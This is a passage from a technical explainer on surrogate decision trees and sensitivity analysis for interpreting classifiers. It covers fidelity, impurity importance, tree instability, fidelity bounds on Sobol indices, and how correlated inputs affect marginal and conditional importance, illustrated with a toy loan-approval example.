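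None of these measures has an agreed pass mark. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) required, among other things, a kappa of at least 0.8 and a correlation of at least 0.85 between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over 49 data sets. The one-split loan tree would miss both, with a kappa of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.77, despite its 87.5% agreement. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) deals with rare classes while the tree is growing. Its algorithm gives each kind of mistake a penalty that depends on the classes involved, so an analyst can increase the penalty for ignoring a rare class.

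A surrogate tree's measured agreement with its model can depend greatly on what counts as a match. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree with 100 leaves to imitate a neural network that chooses actions for a power grid. The tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and in 99.9% when they counted agreement within the top three. A forest of 100 much larger trees agreed with the preferred action in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect the training labels are the cause. For each state, they had drawn three actions at random from the network's probabilities instead of recording its preferred one, and the small tree may have picked up the dominant choice more sharply than the forest did.

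Fidelity usually rises with the size of the tree. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) used trees to imitate several credit-risk classifiers. For one classifier, a tree of depth 6 with 111 nodes matched 94% of outputs. A tree of depth 12 matched all of them, but it had 353 nodes, more than most people would read. They don't mention a separate test set, though, and a tree that deep can partly memorise the cases it was grown on.

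### Reading influence off the tree

The easiest way to see which inputs matter is to look at which ones the tree uses, but an input can be missing because the tree stopped splitting too early. The one-split loan tree uses only A, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that B and C have no role.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, trained a random forest to predict reoffending from the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, then extracted a tree with four levels of tests. Of its 15 splits, seven are on the number of prior offences, six on age, one on sex and one on whether the defendant is African American. The split on race is on the fourth level and covers 918 defendants. A tree one level shorter would not have included race, and an auditor might have found that reassuring. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the forest's predictions still varied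 within a branch by more than chance. In at least two of their cases they found such variation below five levels, so a readable tree may well leave some of it out.

For larger trees, analysts often count splits. Di Castro and Bertini define an input's "rule presence" as the share of internal nodes that use it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used a similar count for trees that imitated the controllers of a team of agents and had about 1,800 internal nodes. The distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of splits, more than any other input. A split counts the same whether it divides all the cases or a handful, so in the loan tree that tests A, then B, then C, each input has a rule presence of one third.

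Impurity importance gives more weight to splits that do more. It adds up the reductions in impurity from all the splits on an input:

Importance of input j = Σ wₜ × (Gₜ − q_L G_L − q_R G_R)

The sum runs over every node t that splits on j. The weight wₜ is the share of all cases that reach the node, Gₜ is the impurity there, G_L and G_R are the impurities of its two branches, and q_L and q_R are the shares of the node's cases that go down each branch. Dividing the result by the impurity at the top of the tree gives the share of that impurity that each input removes. With two classes, the Gini impurity is twice the variance of the 0/1 output, so measuring variance instead would give the same shares.

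In the loan example, the split on A reduces the impurity by 0.281, which is 60% of the initial 0.469. A split on B among applicants without A reduces it by 0.0625, or 13.3%. The last split, on C among applicants with B but not A, removes the remaining 0.125, or 26.7%, so the tree now matches the classifier on every case.

| Order of tests in the loan tree | Fidelity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
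| A only | 87.5% | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B, then C | 100% | 0.600 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| A, then C, then B | 100% | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| B, then A, then C | 100% | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.267 |

B and C play identical roles in the classifier, but whichever one the tree tests second gets twice as much importance as the other. Among applicants without A, testing B first leaves half of those with B approved and half refused. Testing C then separates them completely, so C gets more credit. The tree in the last row imitates the classifier just as accurately but gives B even less importance. CART would not choose that tree, because it always starts with A when it has enough cases.

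The last three trees all compute the same function, so the difference between B and C comes from the order in which each tree tests the inputs. If an analyst shuffled the inputs of any of these trees and counted the changed decisions, the counts for B and C would be equal.

Software often rescales impurity importances so that they add up to 100%, as Di Castro and Bertini do. This hides how much the tree leaves unexplained. In the one-split tree, A's importance would rise from 60% to 100%, and a reader would see no sign that the tree gets one applicant in eight wrong.

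### One classifier, many trees

The tie between B and C also makes the tree unstable. In a random sample of loan applicants, one of the two inputs will look slightly better by chance, and a new sample may well reverse their order. Real classifiers seldom produce exact ties, but near-ties are common, and a different choice near the top of a tree changes everything below it.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of eight data sets, they trained one random forest, then built 100 trees to imitate it, each from newly generated cases, nine times as many as in the training data. On five of the data sets, all 100 trees were different. On the other three, there were 99, 93 and 70 different trees. Because the forest stayed the same, all the variation came from the generated cases.

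These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement about which inputs matter. Zhou and colleagues treated two trees as different if any split used a different input or threshold, so two trees that split income at slightly different values counted separately. But the results still show that the exact rules in a single surrogate tree can be largely accidental.

One way to make the tree more stable is to keep generating cases until a new sample would be unlikely to change the choice of split. At each node, the algorithm compares the best split with every alternative and estimates the chance that a new sample would reverse their order. If those chances add up to more than 10%, it generates more cases. Halving the gap between two splits quadruples the number of cases required. With a limit of 500,000 cases per split, the number of different trees among 100 fell to between 4 and 41. In one example,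 86 of the 100 trees were identical. That tree replaced an 88-question screening test for depression with at most five questions and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time.

The stabilised trees were not noticeably better than the unstable ones at imitating the forests. Both kinds agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases or more. An analyst therefore has to extract the tree several times and compare the results to detect instability, because checking fidelity won't reveal it.

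Bastani and colleagues found that more queries helped their method too. When they compared ten trees extracted from the diabetes forest in pairs, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical with 2,000 cases per node, and 67% with 20,000. The figures for born-again trees were 22% and 25%. They also proved that, as the number of cases grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step search would grow with unlimited data. That tree may still imitate the classifier poorly if its size is limited, and the proof assumes that no two splits tie for best. In the loan example, B and C tie at the second split, so no number of queries would settle which should come first.

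*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a more direct method, which generates new cases many times at each node, finds the best single split each time, and keeps the most common split. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), Zhou, Xu and Hooker extended the testing idea to other readable surrogates, including lists of rules and mathematical formulas.

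Stability is useful, but it can hide a tie between inputs. Software that breaks ties by taking the first column will put B before C in every loan tree, and B's importance will be 0.133 every time. An analyst would learn more from seeing that half the trees put B first and half put C first.

### Exact trees

An analyst who can see inside the classifier can avoid imitation errors entirely. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow a single linear formula within each of many regions of the input space. In the most common kind, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A decision tree can therefore reproduce the network exactly by testing each unit in turn.

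Suppose the lender's classifier is a network with one hidden unit. If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, it calculates

score = A + max(0, B + C − 1)

and approves anyone with a score of at least 1. This is the same rule as before. The unit is on when B + C is greater than 1, so the converted tree asks about that first. If the answer is yes, the applicant has both B and C and gets the loan. Otherwise the score is just A, so the tree tests A. This tree is exact, and because B and C share a single test, there is no need to put one before the other.

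The tree is also easy to read, but only because the network is so small. Each test in a converted network can involve every input, so with the 384 inputs in the diabetes example, a single node might test whether a weighted sum of 384 numbers is greater than zero. The tree can also become very large. Forty hidden units have more than a trillion combinations of on and off, and although many of these can never occur, the rest may be far too many to read. An analyst could prune the tree or limit each test to one input, but then it would no longer match the network exactly.

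Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended earlier conversions to more kinds of network, including those commonly used for images and sequences, and reduced the time and memory they need. Networks with smooth units don't convert exactly, but a series of straight lines can approximate each unit, though this adds branches to the tree.

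A random forest can also be converted exactly into a single tree, and the tree's tests can stay simple. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to turn any forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. That tree can still be very large, and it is hard to find. Even checking whether a given tree always gives the same output as a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

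Monke and colleagues accept that their exact trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate an importance score for each input. The result is a list of numbers much like the one that sensitivity analysis produces.

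## When must the two methods agree?

In a loan tree that tests A first, A's impurity importance is 60%, the same as its first-order index. This is because Gini impurity is proportional to the variance of the 0/1 output, so a tree and a sensitivity analysis divide up the same quantity. Each split separates the variance at its node into variance between the two branches, which counts towards the tested input's importance, and variance within them, which later splits may remove. The two methods can still divide the total differently if the inputs interact or are correlated. We assume for now that the inputs are independent and that the analyst uses a single query distribution throughout.

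### Inputs that add up

Suppose the lender gives applicants three points for A, two for B and one for C, and reports the total. This score is additive, meaning it sums separate contributions from each input, with no interactions. An input worth k points that is "yes" half the time contributes a variance of k²/4, so A contributes 9/4, B contributes 1 and C contributes 1/4. Their shares of the total variance are 64%, 29% and 7%. Without interactions, each share is that input's first-order index, total index and Shapley effect.

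A tree that imitates the score gives the same shares, whatever order it tests the inputs in. Whether it tests C first or last, the two branches of each split on C have average scores that differ by one point, and the splits on C remove a total variance of 1/4.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved a version of this for numerical inputs. The result holds when the target is a sum of continuous functions, each of one input, plus Gaussian noise, and the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As the data grow and the tree gets deeper, each input's impurity importance approaches the variance of its own function, and this limit is the same for every tree that CART could grow. Scornet adds that permutation importance approaches twice this value, the same factor of two that relates permutation importance to the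 unnormalised total index.

The tree must also stop growing while its leaves still hold many cases. A tree with one case per leaf also fits the noise, and its importances add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise. Scornet therefore warns against ever using importances from a fully grown tree. This is less of a problem for surrogates, because a classifier normally returns the same output for the same case, and the analyst can generate more cases. But a split on a handful of cases can still look useful by chance.

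Scornet considers only numerical outputs, on the grounds that additive models have no equivalent in classification. To see why for a classifier that returns only labels, suppose its 0/1 output were a sum of separate contributions from its inputs, and two inputs both affected it. Changing either input from a value that contributes less to one that contributes more would have to raise the output by 1, so changing both would raise it by 2, which is impossible. A classifier of this kind that uses more than one input therefore can't be additive and must have interactions.

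If the lender approves everyone with a points score of at least three, A is enough by itself, and so are B and C together, which is exactly how the loan classifier behaves. B contributes four times as much variance as C to the score, but the two have equal influence on the decision. An analyst might be able to use the additive result if they can query the score behind a decision, but not if they see only decisions.

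### How far interactions can separate them

When inputs interact, an input's importance depends on where the tree tests it. If the tree tests the inputs in the same order on every path, the first input's importance equals its first-order index and the last input's equals its total index. In the tree that tests A, then B, then C, the importance of C is therefore its total index, 0.267, although its first-order index is 0.067.

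More generally, if a tree reproduces the classifier exactly and each of its tests uses one input, every input's share of the impurity importance lies between its first-order index and its total index. To see why, we can follow B down the tree. At each node, we use the cases that reach it to calculate the variance of B's main effect and the average variance that remains in the classifier's output once we know all the other inputs.

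- A split on another input can't reduce the first quantity, averaged over the branches, and may increase it, because effects of B that cancelled out in the whole group may no longer cancel within each branch. It leaves the average of the second quantity unchanged.
- A split on B reduces the first quantity by exactly the importance that B gains, and the second by at least that much.
- In an exact tree, both quantities are zero at the leaves.

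B's importance must therefore be at least the first quantity at the top of the tree and at most the second. Dividing these two quantities by the output variance gives B's first-order and total indices.

If there are no interactions, the two limits coincide and the methods must agree. Otherwise, they must still both rank one input above another when the first input's first-order index exceeds the second's total index. A's first-order index is 0.600, and the total indices of B and C are both 0.267, so every exact loan tree ranks A first. The indices don't determine the order of B and C.

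Even in a tree that imitates the classifier badly, an input's importance can't exceed its total index in the classifier, as long as the analyst measures the splits on plenty of cases and doesn't rescale the importances to add up to 100%. A high importance is therefore good evidence that the input influences the classifier, but a low one may only mean that the tree stopped early or tested the input in an unfavourable place.

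The limits can also be too wide to be useful. For the lender who approves applicants with exactly one of A and B, both inputs have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. In a tree that reproduces this rule, the input tested first gets no importance and the other gets all of it. CART might not grow this tree, because neither input reduces the impurity at the first split, and software that requires a reduction would stop there.

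Scornet found a milder version of the same effect in a target that multiplies its inputs together. With two inputs, the first split removes 4/16 of a unit of variance, and the splits on the other input at the next level remove 5/16, although the two inputs play identical roles. Scornet concludes that a single tree may be enough to predict such a target, but that accurate importances require an average over many shallow trees. This is a difficulty for surrogates, because people usually use one to get a single tree they can read.

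### Averaging over many trees

The two methods agree exactly for one kind of average, even when inputs interact. *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) studies trees that choose each test at random from the inputs not yet used on that path. Each test has one branch for every value of the input, and each path continues until it has used every input. With unlimited trees and data, an input's importance is a weighted average of the impurity it removes when tested after each possible set of other inputs.

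In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021), Sutera, Louppe and colleagues recognised the weights as those in Shapley's rule. Both papers mainly use entropy, another measure of impurity, but the results also hold for variance. The average importances for the loan classifier are therefore its Shapley effects.

| Shares for the loan classifier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
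| First-order index | 0.600 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Total index | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Exact tree: A, then B, then C | 0.600 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Exact tree: B, then C, then A | 0.800 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Average over trees with random tests | 0.689 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Average over CART trees, breaking ties at random | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The last row shows that averaging doesn't remove every difference. It makes B and C equally important, but CART always tests A first, so A never gets the extra importance it would have if tested further down. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. In ordinary trees, the best inputs stay near the top and the weaker ones near the bottom, so each input's importance reflects only some of the combinations that include it.

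The effect can be large. Louppe and colleagues measured how important each of a digital display's seven segments is for identifying the digit shown. When they always chose the best test instead of a random one, the importance of the lower-left segment rose from 0.66 to 0.84 bits, and that of the lower-right segment fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The total stayed at 3.32 bits. The segments are correlated, so interactions aren't the only cause of these changes.

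Sutera and colleagues report that, with unlimited data, the importances in a fully developed ordinary tree still add up to everything the inputs explain about the output, and an irrelevant input still gets zero. But a relevant input may also get zero, and two inputs that are equally informative on average may get different scores.

Stopping early can also lower an input's importance. Louppe and colleagues showed that when trees with random tests stop at depth q, an input's importance includes only what it adds when fewer than q other inputs are already known. In the loan example, A's 0.689 consists of 0.200 from the first level, 0.222 from the second and 0.267 from the third. Stopping after two levels would leave A with 0.422.

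### What high fidelity guarantees

An analyst can avoid impurity importance by running the same sensitivity analysis on the classifier and on the surrogate. Engineers often do something similar when a model is slow to run, calculating its sensitivity indices on a faster stand-in. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) separates the sampling error in such a calculation from the error caused by using the stand-in. The surrogate's fidelity limits the second error, and deriving that limit takes only a few lines.

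Let f be the classifier and g the surrogate. For any function h, write ‖h‖ for its root mean square, which we get by squaring its value on each case, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Now take one input, i. Average f over that input while holding the others fixed, and subtract the result from f. What remains, R_i f, is the part of the output that the other inputs can't explain. Its mean square is the unnormalised total index of i, which we can call U_i(f), so

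√U_i(f) = ‖R_i f‖

Taking out everything the other inputs explain is a projection. It splits a function into two uncorrelated parts and keeps one of them, so the result is never larger than the original: ‖R_i h‖ ≤ ‖h‖. It also makes no difference whether we subtract g from f before or after the projection. And since one side of a triangle is never shorter than the difference between the other two,

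|√U_i(f) − √U_i(g)| ≤ ‖R_i(f − g)‖ ≤ ‖f − g‖

The square roots of the two unnormalised total indices therefore differ by at most the root mean squared difference between the classifier and the surrogate.

With yes/no outputs, the mean squared difference is simply the disagreement rate. If the surrogate ignores input i, then U_i(g) is zero, and

total index of i in the classifier ≤ disagreement rate / output variance

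When a classifier outputs yes half the time, its output variance is 0.25. A surrogate with 95% fidelity can then leave out an input with a total index of up to 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. At 90% fidelity, the limit is 40%.

A classifier can reach these limits. Suppose one makes a balanced decision from several inputs, then reverses it for the one applicant in twenty whose file has a certain mark. A surrogate that copies everything except the reversal has 95% fidelity, and the mark it ignores has a total index of 19%.

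We can check the bound using the one-split loan tree, which ignores B and C. The tree disagrees with the classifier on 1/8 of applicants, and the variance of the classifier's output is 15/64, so B and C can each have a total index of at most 0.53. Each actually has a total index of 0.267, exactly half the limit. The tree uses A, and the bound implies that A's total index in the classifier is at least 0.09. The actual value is 0.80, so the lower bound is correct but very weak here.

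### Rare classes

The limit gets looser as the classes become less balanced, because the output variance shrinks while a given fidelity still allows the same number of disagreements.

| Share of cases in the rarer class | Limit at 99% fidelity | Limit at 95% fidelity | Limit at 90% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 5% | 21% | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none |

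"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%, which rules nothing out. If only 5% of cases are positive, a tree that always predicts "no" has 95% fidelity and ignores every input. In the lender example, the fraud flag decides every refusal, but a surrogate that approves everyone still matches 95% of the decisions. CART would probably find a rule as obvious as the fraud flag, but it could easily miss a rare class that depends on a combination of several inputs.

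A surrogate needs 99.05% fidelity to keep the limit at 20% if the rarer class makes up 5% of cases, and 99.8% if it makes up 1%. The test set has to be large enough to measure fidelity this precisely. Even with balanced classes, an analyst who finds 50 disagreements in 1,000 test cases can't rule out a true disagreement rate of about 6.5%, which would raise the limit from 20% to 26%.

Explained variance adjusts for the imbalance because it divides the mean squared difference by the output variance. That ratio is 1 − R², so the total index of any input the surrogate ignores can't exceed 1 − R². The tree that always predicts "no" has an R² slightly below zero, which makes its failure obvious.

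This form of the bound also applies when the leaves return rates instead of labels. With approval rates, the one-split loan tree has an R² of 0.60, which lowers the limit for B and C from 0.53 to 0.40. The analyst can calculate R² from the unscaled impurity importances, because Scornet showed that in any tree, with or without interactions, their sum divided by the output variance equals R². In the one-split tree this gives 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 is exactly the total index of B and C as a pair.

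### Which comparison does the bound cover?

*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) proved a closely related result for the normalised indices. Replacing a model with a surrogate can't change any first-order or total index by more than the root mean squared difference between the two, divided by the standard deviation of the model's output. For a balanced classifier and a surrogate with 95% fidelity, the bound allows an error of up to 0.45. To guarantee that every index is within 0.1, the surrogate would need 99.75% fidelity. Panin also constructed numerical functions that reach the more detailed version of the bound, so that version can't be tightened without assuming more about the models.

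The same result can show that an input matters. Panin notes that if an input's total index in the stand-in exceeds the square of that ratio, the original model must use the input. For the one-split loan tree, the squared ratio is 0.53 and A's total index in the tree is 1, so an analyst who knew only the tree and its fidelity could be sure that the classifier uses A.

But the bound applies only when the analyst uses the same sensitivity measure, under the same query distribution, on both models. It doesn't cover a comparison between the classifier's sensitivity indices and the surrogate's impurity importances, which is easier to make because tree software reports impurity importances automatically. For example, B has the same total index in every exact loan tree, but its impurity importance depends on the order of the tests. To check whether the surrogate depends on the same inputs as the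 classifier, an analyst should shuffle the inputs of both models and ignore the importances that the software reports.

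## What happens when inputs are correlated?

The inputs in the loan applicant example have been independent so far, but the inputs to real classifiers seldom are. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that often cause problems for standard explanation methods.

Suppose the lender's data contain a fourth yes/no fact, D, which always equals A, like the duplicate box on the application form described earlier. The classifier follows the same rule as before and never uses D.

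### A perfect imitation that tests the wrong input

On past applications, a split on D reduces the impurity by 0.281, exactly as much as a split on A. If the software breaks the tie by picking D, the tree tests D, then B, then C. This tree matches every decision, so its fidelity is 100%. It would also score 100% on a new sample of applicants, because D equals A for them too.

The tree does much worse if the analyst generates applicants by drawing A and D independently. A and D then differ for half of applicants. A quarter of these have both B and C, so the tree and the classifier both approve them. For the other three-quarters, the classifier uses A and the tree uses D, so they disagree. They therefore disagree on 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of all applicants, which gives the tree a fidelity of 62.5%, the same as a tree that approves everyone.

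Sensitivity analysis has the same ambiguity, because there are two ways to choose a new value for an input. *Marginal* sampling draws it from the input's overall distribution regardless of the other inputs, as ordinary shuffling does. *Conditional* sampling draws it from cases with the same values of the other inputs, which keeps the correlation. The two methods are equivalent when the inputs are independent.

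Marginal sampling gives D no influence, since shuffling D can't change a decision that doesn't depend on it. Shuffling A still changes 37.5% of decisions, so A's total index is still 0.80. Keeping the correlation gives very different answers:

- **First-order index of D.** Learning D reveals A, so it moves the expected output exactly as far as learning A does. D's first-order index is therefore 0.60, the same as A's.
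- **Total index of A.** Someone who already knows B, C and D can read A off D and work out the decision, so no variance remains and the index is zero. D's total index is zero as well.

| Measure | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index, A and D varied independently | 0.80 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| First-order index, correlation kept | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Total index, correlation kept | 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

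With independent inputs, an input's first-order index can never exceed its total index. With correlated inputs it can, even when the correlation is imperfect. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out the case of a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, where the inputs are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The ignored input has a first-order index of ρ² and a total index of zero. The returned input has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, the ignored input's first-order index is 0.81, and the total index of the only input the model uses is 0.19.

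Impurity importance also becomes less informative. When the inputs were independent, a high value was good evidence of influence. In the tree that tests D first, however, D's importance is 0.60 although the classifier never reads D. The fidelity bound still holds for real applicants, and it correctly limits A's total index to zero, because this tree never tests A. But that index no longer shows whether the classifier reads A.

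### Applicants who don't exist

In the loan example, marginal sampling credits A and not D, which seems right. However, when an analyst shuffles A, the only decisions that change are for applicants who have only one of A and D, and no such applicant exists. We know how the loan classifier treats these made-up applicants because we know its rule. If a classifier had instead learned from data, its training data would have included no such applicants, so its decisions about them may be arbitrary.

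Consider four classifiers that all approve applicants with both B and C, but differ in who else they approve.

| Also approves applicants with | Decisions changed by shuffling A | Decisions changed by shuffling D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 37.5% |
| both A and D | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| either A or D | 18.75% | 18.75% |

All four classifiers make the same decision about every real applicant, so training data gives no reason to prefer one over another. Marginal sampling can distinguish the first two only because it queries them about impossible applicants. Conditional sampling never includes such applicants, so it gives the same result for all four.

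Real data sets have the same problem. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, illustrate it with the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements in which long petals are also wide. On a plot of length against width, the real flowers lie in a narrow diagonal band. Resampling only the widths moves many points far outside this band. An analyst might then ask the classifier to label a petal 1.5 cm long and 2 cm wide. Smith and colleagues ask what an explanation built on such points can reveal about a model, and note that LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular explanation methods, usually sample in this way.

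Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, showed how correlated inputs can distort a permutation importance ranking. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked those two above the other inputs of equal weight, and often above the ninth. The ranking for linear models was still correct.

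A smaller simulation helps to explain why. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases in which the outcome depended only on the first of two correlated inputs. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended on the first input, as they should. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree took its prediction from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions varied with both inputs. Shuffling moves many cases into those corners, which makes the second input look important. Neural networks' errors were less predictable. When 100 networks were trained on such data, their predictions differed from one another far more in the corners than elsewhere.

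The forest's output does depend on the second input in those corners, so this doesn't quite show that permutation importance misdescribes the forest. The mistake is to conclude that the second input affects the outcome, or that it matters for the cases the forest will be used on.

Predictions far from the data can also be absurd. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 areas. One was a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of inputs and fitted held-out data well. Shuffling its zoning variable increased the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of house prices was only 84. With sampling that kept the correlations, the increase was 0.72, and the variable went from the most important to a minor one. SHAP also gave the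 local tax rate a contribution of $448,000 to the predicted price of a house worth $8,800, and one of the predictions used to calculate that contribution was about minus a million dollars. The random forest was much less affected, partly because a forest averages prices in its training data and can't predict one outside their range.

### True to the model or true to the data?

One side of the debate holds that an input the model never uses should get no credit. Marginal sampling always meets this requirement, but conditional sampling can violate it, as with D's first-order index. The other side objects to judging a model by its outputs on impossible combinations of inputs, and wants an explanation to account for the relationships in the data.

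*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that both sides are right for some purposes. Its experiments compare marginal and conditional versions of SHAP. In one, a linear model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Marginal SHAP gave no credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, while conditional SHAP gave it some credit and gave less to the four inputs the model used.

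The evidence for marginal sampling comes from an experiment on a model that predicted defaults on real loans. For each applicant, the experimenters ranked the inputs by their marginal and conditional SHAP values, then followed each ranking in order, setting up to ten inputs to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear, and in a linear model an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly how far the log-odds move when that input is set to its average. The experiment still shows that the conditional ranking can lead an applicant to change inputs the model ignores.

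Conditional values did better in an experiment that used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it shared credit with the dropped genes. Marginal values did about as well when the model was trained with a method that spreads weight across correlated genes, and this took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. But this alternative requires training a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

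The purpose matters in the loan example too. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's software reads D needs marginal sampling. But suppose D were a protected characteristic such as sex. The lender could truthfully say that its classifier never reads D, while approving everyone in one group and only a quarter of the other. A regulator would want to know about this disparity. D's first-order index of 0.60 reveals it, although comparing the two approval rates would be simpler.

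Some of the disagreement is about what the right answer is, so better estimates won't settle it. Borgonovo and colleagues reused Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation. Hooker and Mentch hold that the two correlated inputs should be as important as the others with a weight of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues instead take the true importance to be twice the conditional total index, which falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for each of the two inputs when their correlation rises to 0.9. The other inputs of equal weight stay at about 0.17. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and calculates both versions for four prediction tasks on US census data.

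*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the answer depends on why the inputs are correlated. Its method considers how changing one input would affect the others. If two inputs are correlated only because they share a cause, changing one doesn't change the other, and the causal values match the marginal ones. If each input affects the other, the causal values match the conditional ones. In the loan example, D should get credit if acquiring D caused an applicant to acquire A, but not if A caused D. The distinction is sensible, but to use it an analyst has to know the causal structure, which they can't get from the classifier.

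Marginal sampling is better for the narrower question of which inputs influence the classifier itself, because an input influences the classifier if changing that input alone changes the output. A report of the results should still include a warning when most of the output changes come from cases that never occur.

### Conditional sampling and its limits

Conditional sampling avoids impossible cases, but it requires a model of how each input depends on all the others. One method, from Borgonovo and colleagues, converts each input to a bell-shaped scale by rank, predicts it from the other inputs, and shuffles only the prediction errors. It then adds the shuffled errors to the predictions and converts the results back to the original scale. The new cases follow the original distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) warns that shuffling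 prediction errors requires the errors to be independent of the other inputs, which is a restrictive assumption in general.

The R package *xplainfi* (2026) lets the analyst choose which other inputs to hold fixed when resampling one. Holding none fixed gives ordinary permutation importance, and holding all of them fixed gives conditional importance. In the loan example, holding B and C fixed gives A an importance of 37.5%, but also holding D fixed reduces this to zero. The package offers several ways to draw the new values, including a tree-based method that can handle a mix of numerical and categorical inputs.

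The sampler doesn't always have to be accurate, because *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports that either a good sampler or a good predictive model is enough to detect inputs that add nothing once the others are known. It also notes that ordinary t-tests aren't valid for these scores, because the scores' variance vanishes when the input is irrelevant. *LUCID* (2026) calculates conditional importance for individual cases, and these values average to the global score. If a model returns its first input when its third input is positive and its second input otherwise, the first input gets no importance in any case where the third is negative, which a global average doesn't show.

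None of this helps with exact duplicates. Conditional sampling gives both A and D a score of zero, so a reader could conclude that the classifier uses neither. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for scores inflated by extrapolation, simulates two perfectly dependent inputs. Their ordinary permutation scores were much higher than their conditional scores, yet both inputs were more useful for prediction than most of the others. A gap between the two scores can therefore mean that the model behaves strangely away from the data, or only that another input carries the same information. In the loan example, the gap for A is as large as it could be even though the classifier behaves regularly.

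Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing or shuffling an input and training a new model. This avoids impossible cases, but it measures what the input adds to prediction beyond what the other inputs provide. A lender who removed A and retrained would get a classifier that used D and made the same decisions, so A's score would again be zero. The method also requires the training data, which someone outside the company may not have.

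### Sharing the credit, or grouping the inputs

Shapley effects still add up to 1 when the inputs are correlated, and they can't be negative. In the loan example, whichever of A and D joins second adds nothing to the explained variance. Averaging over all 24 orders gives A and D 0.328 each, and B and C 0.172 each.

Iooss and Prieur argue that an effect close to zero shows that an input contributes little through either interactions or correlation, which makes the measure useful for deciding which inputs to leave out. A large effect is harder to interpret, since D gets almost a third of the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it. Adding D to the list of inputs also raises the effects of B and C from 0.156 to 0.172, although neither the classifier nor the applicants have changed. The calculation also requires a lot of computation. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 evaluations for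 a function of three inputs.

Grouping correlated inputs is simpler. If the analyst treats A and D as one input and shuffles them together, every applicant this creates is possible, and 37.5% of decisions change. The pair has a first-order index of 0.60, a total index of 0.80 and a Shapley effect of 0.689, the same values A had before D was added. B and C also return to their earlier values. Iooss and Prieur find grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need a figure for each input. Groups are also hard to choose when nearly every input has some correlation with every other.

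### Scoring the tree on both distributions

To check whether a surrogate tree uses the right member of a group of correlated inputs, an analyst can measure its fidelity on real cases and again on cases that break the correlation. The tree that tests D scores 100% on the real cases and 62.5% on the others, while a tree that tests A scores 100% on both. A large drop means that the tree has picked a stand-in or that the classifier behaves erratically where it has no data. The cases on which the tree and the classifier disagree can help show which explanation is right. In the loan example, the classifier follows A in all of these cases, which suggests that D is a stand-in.

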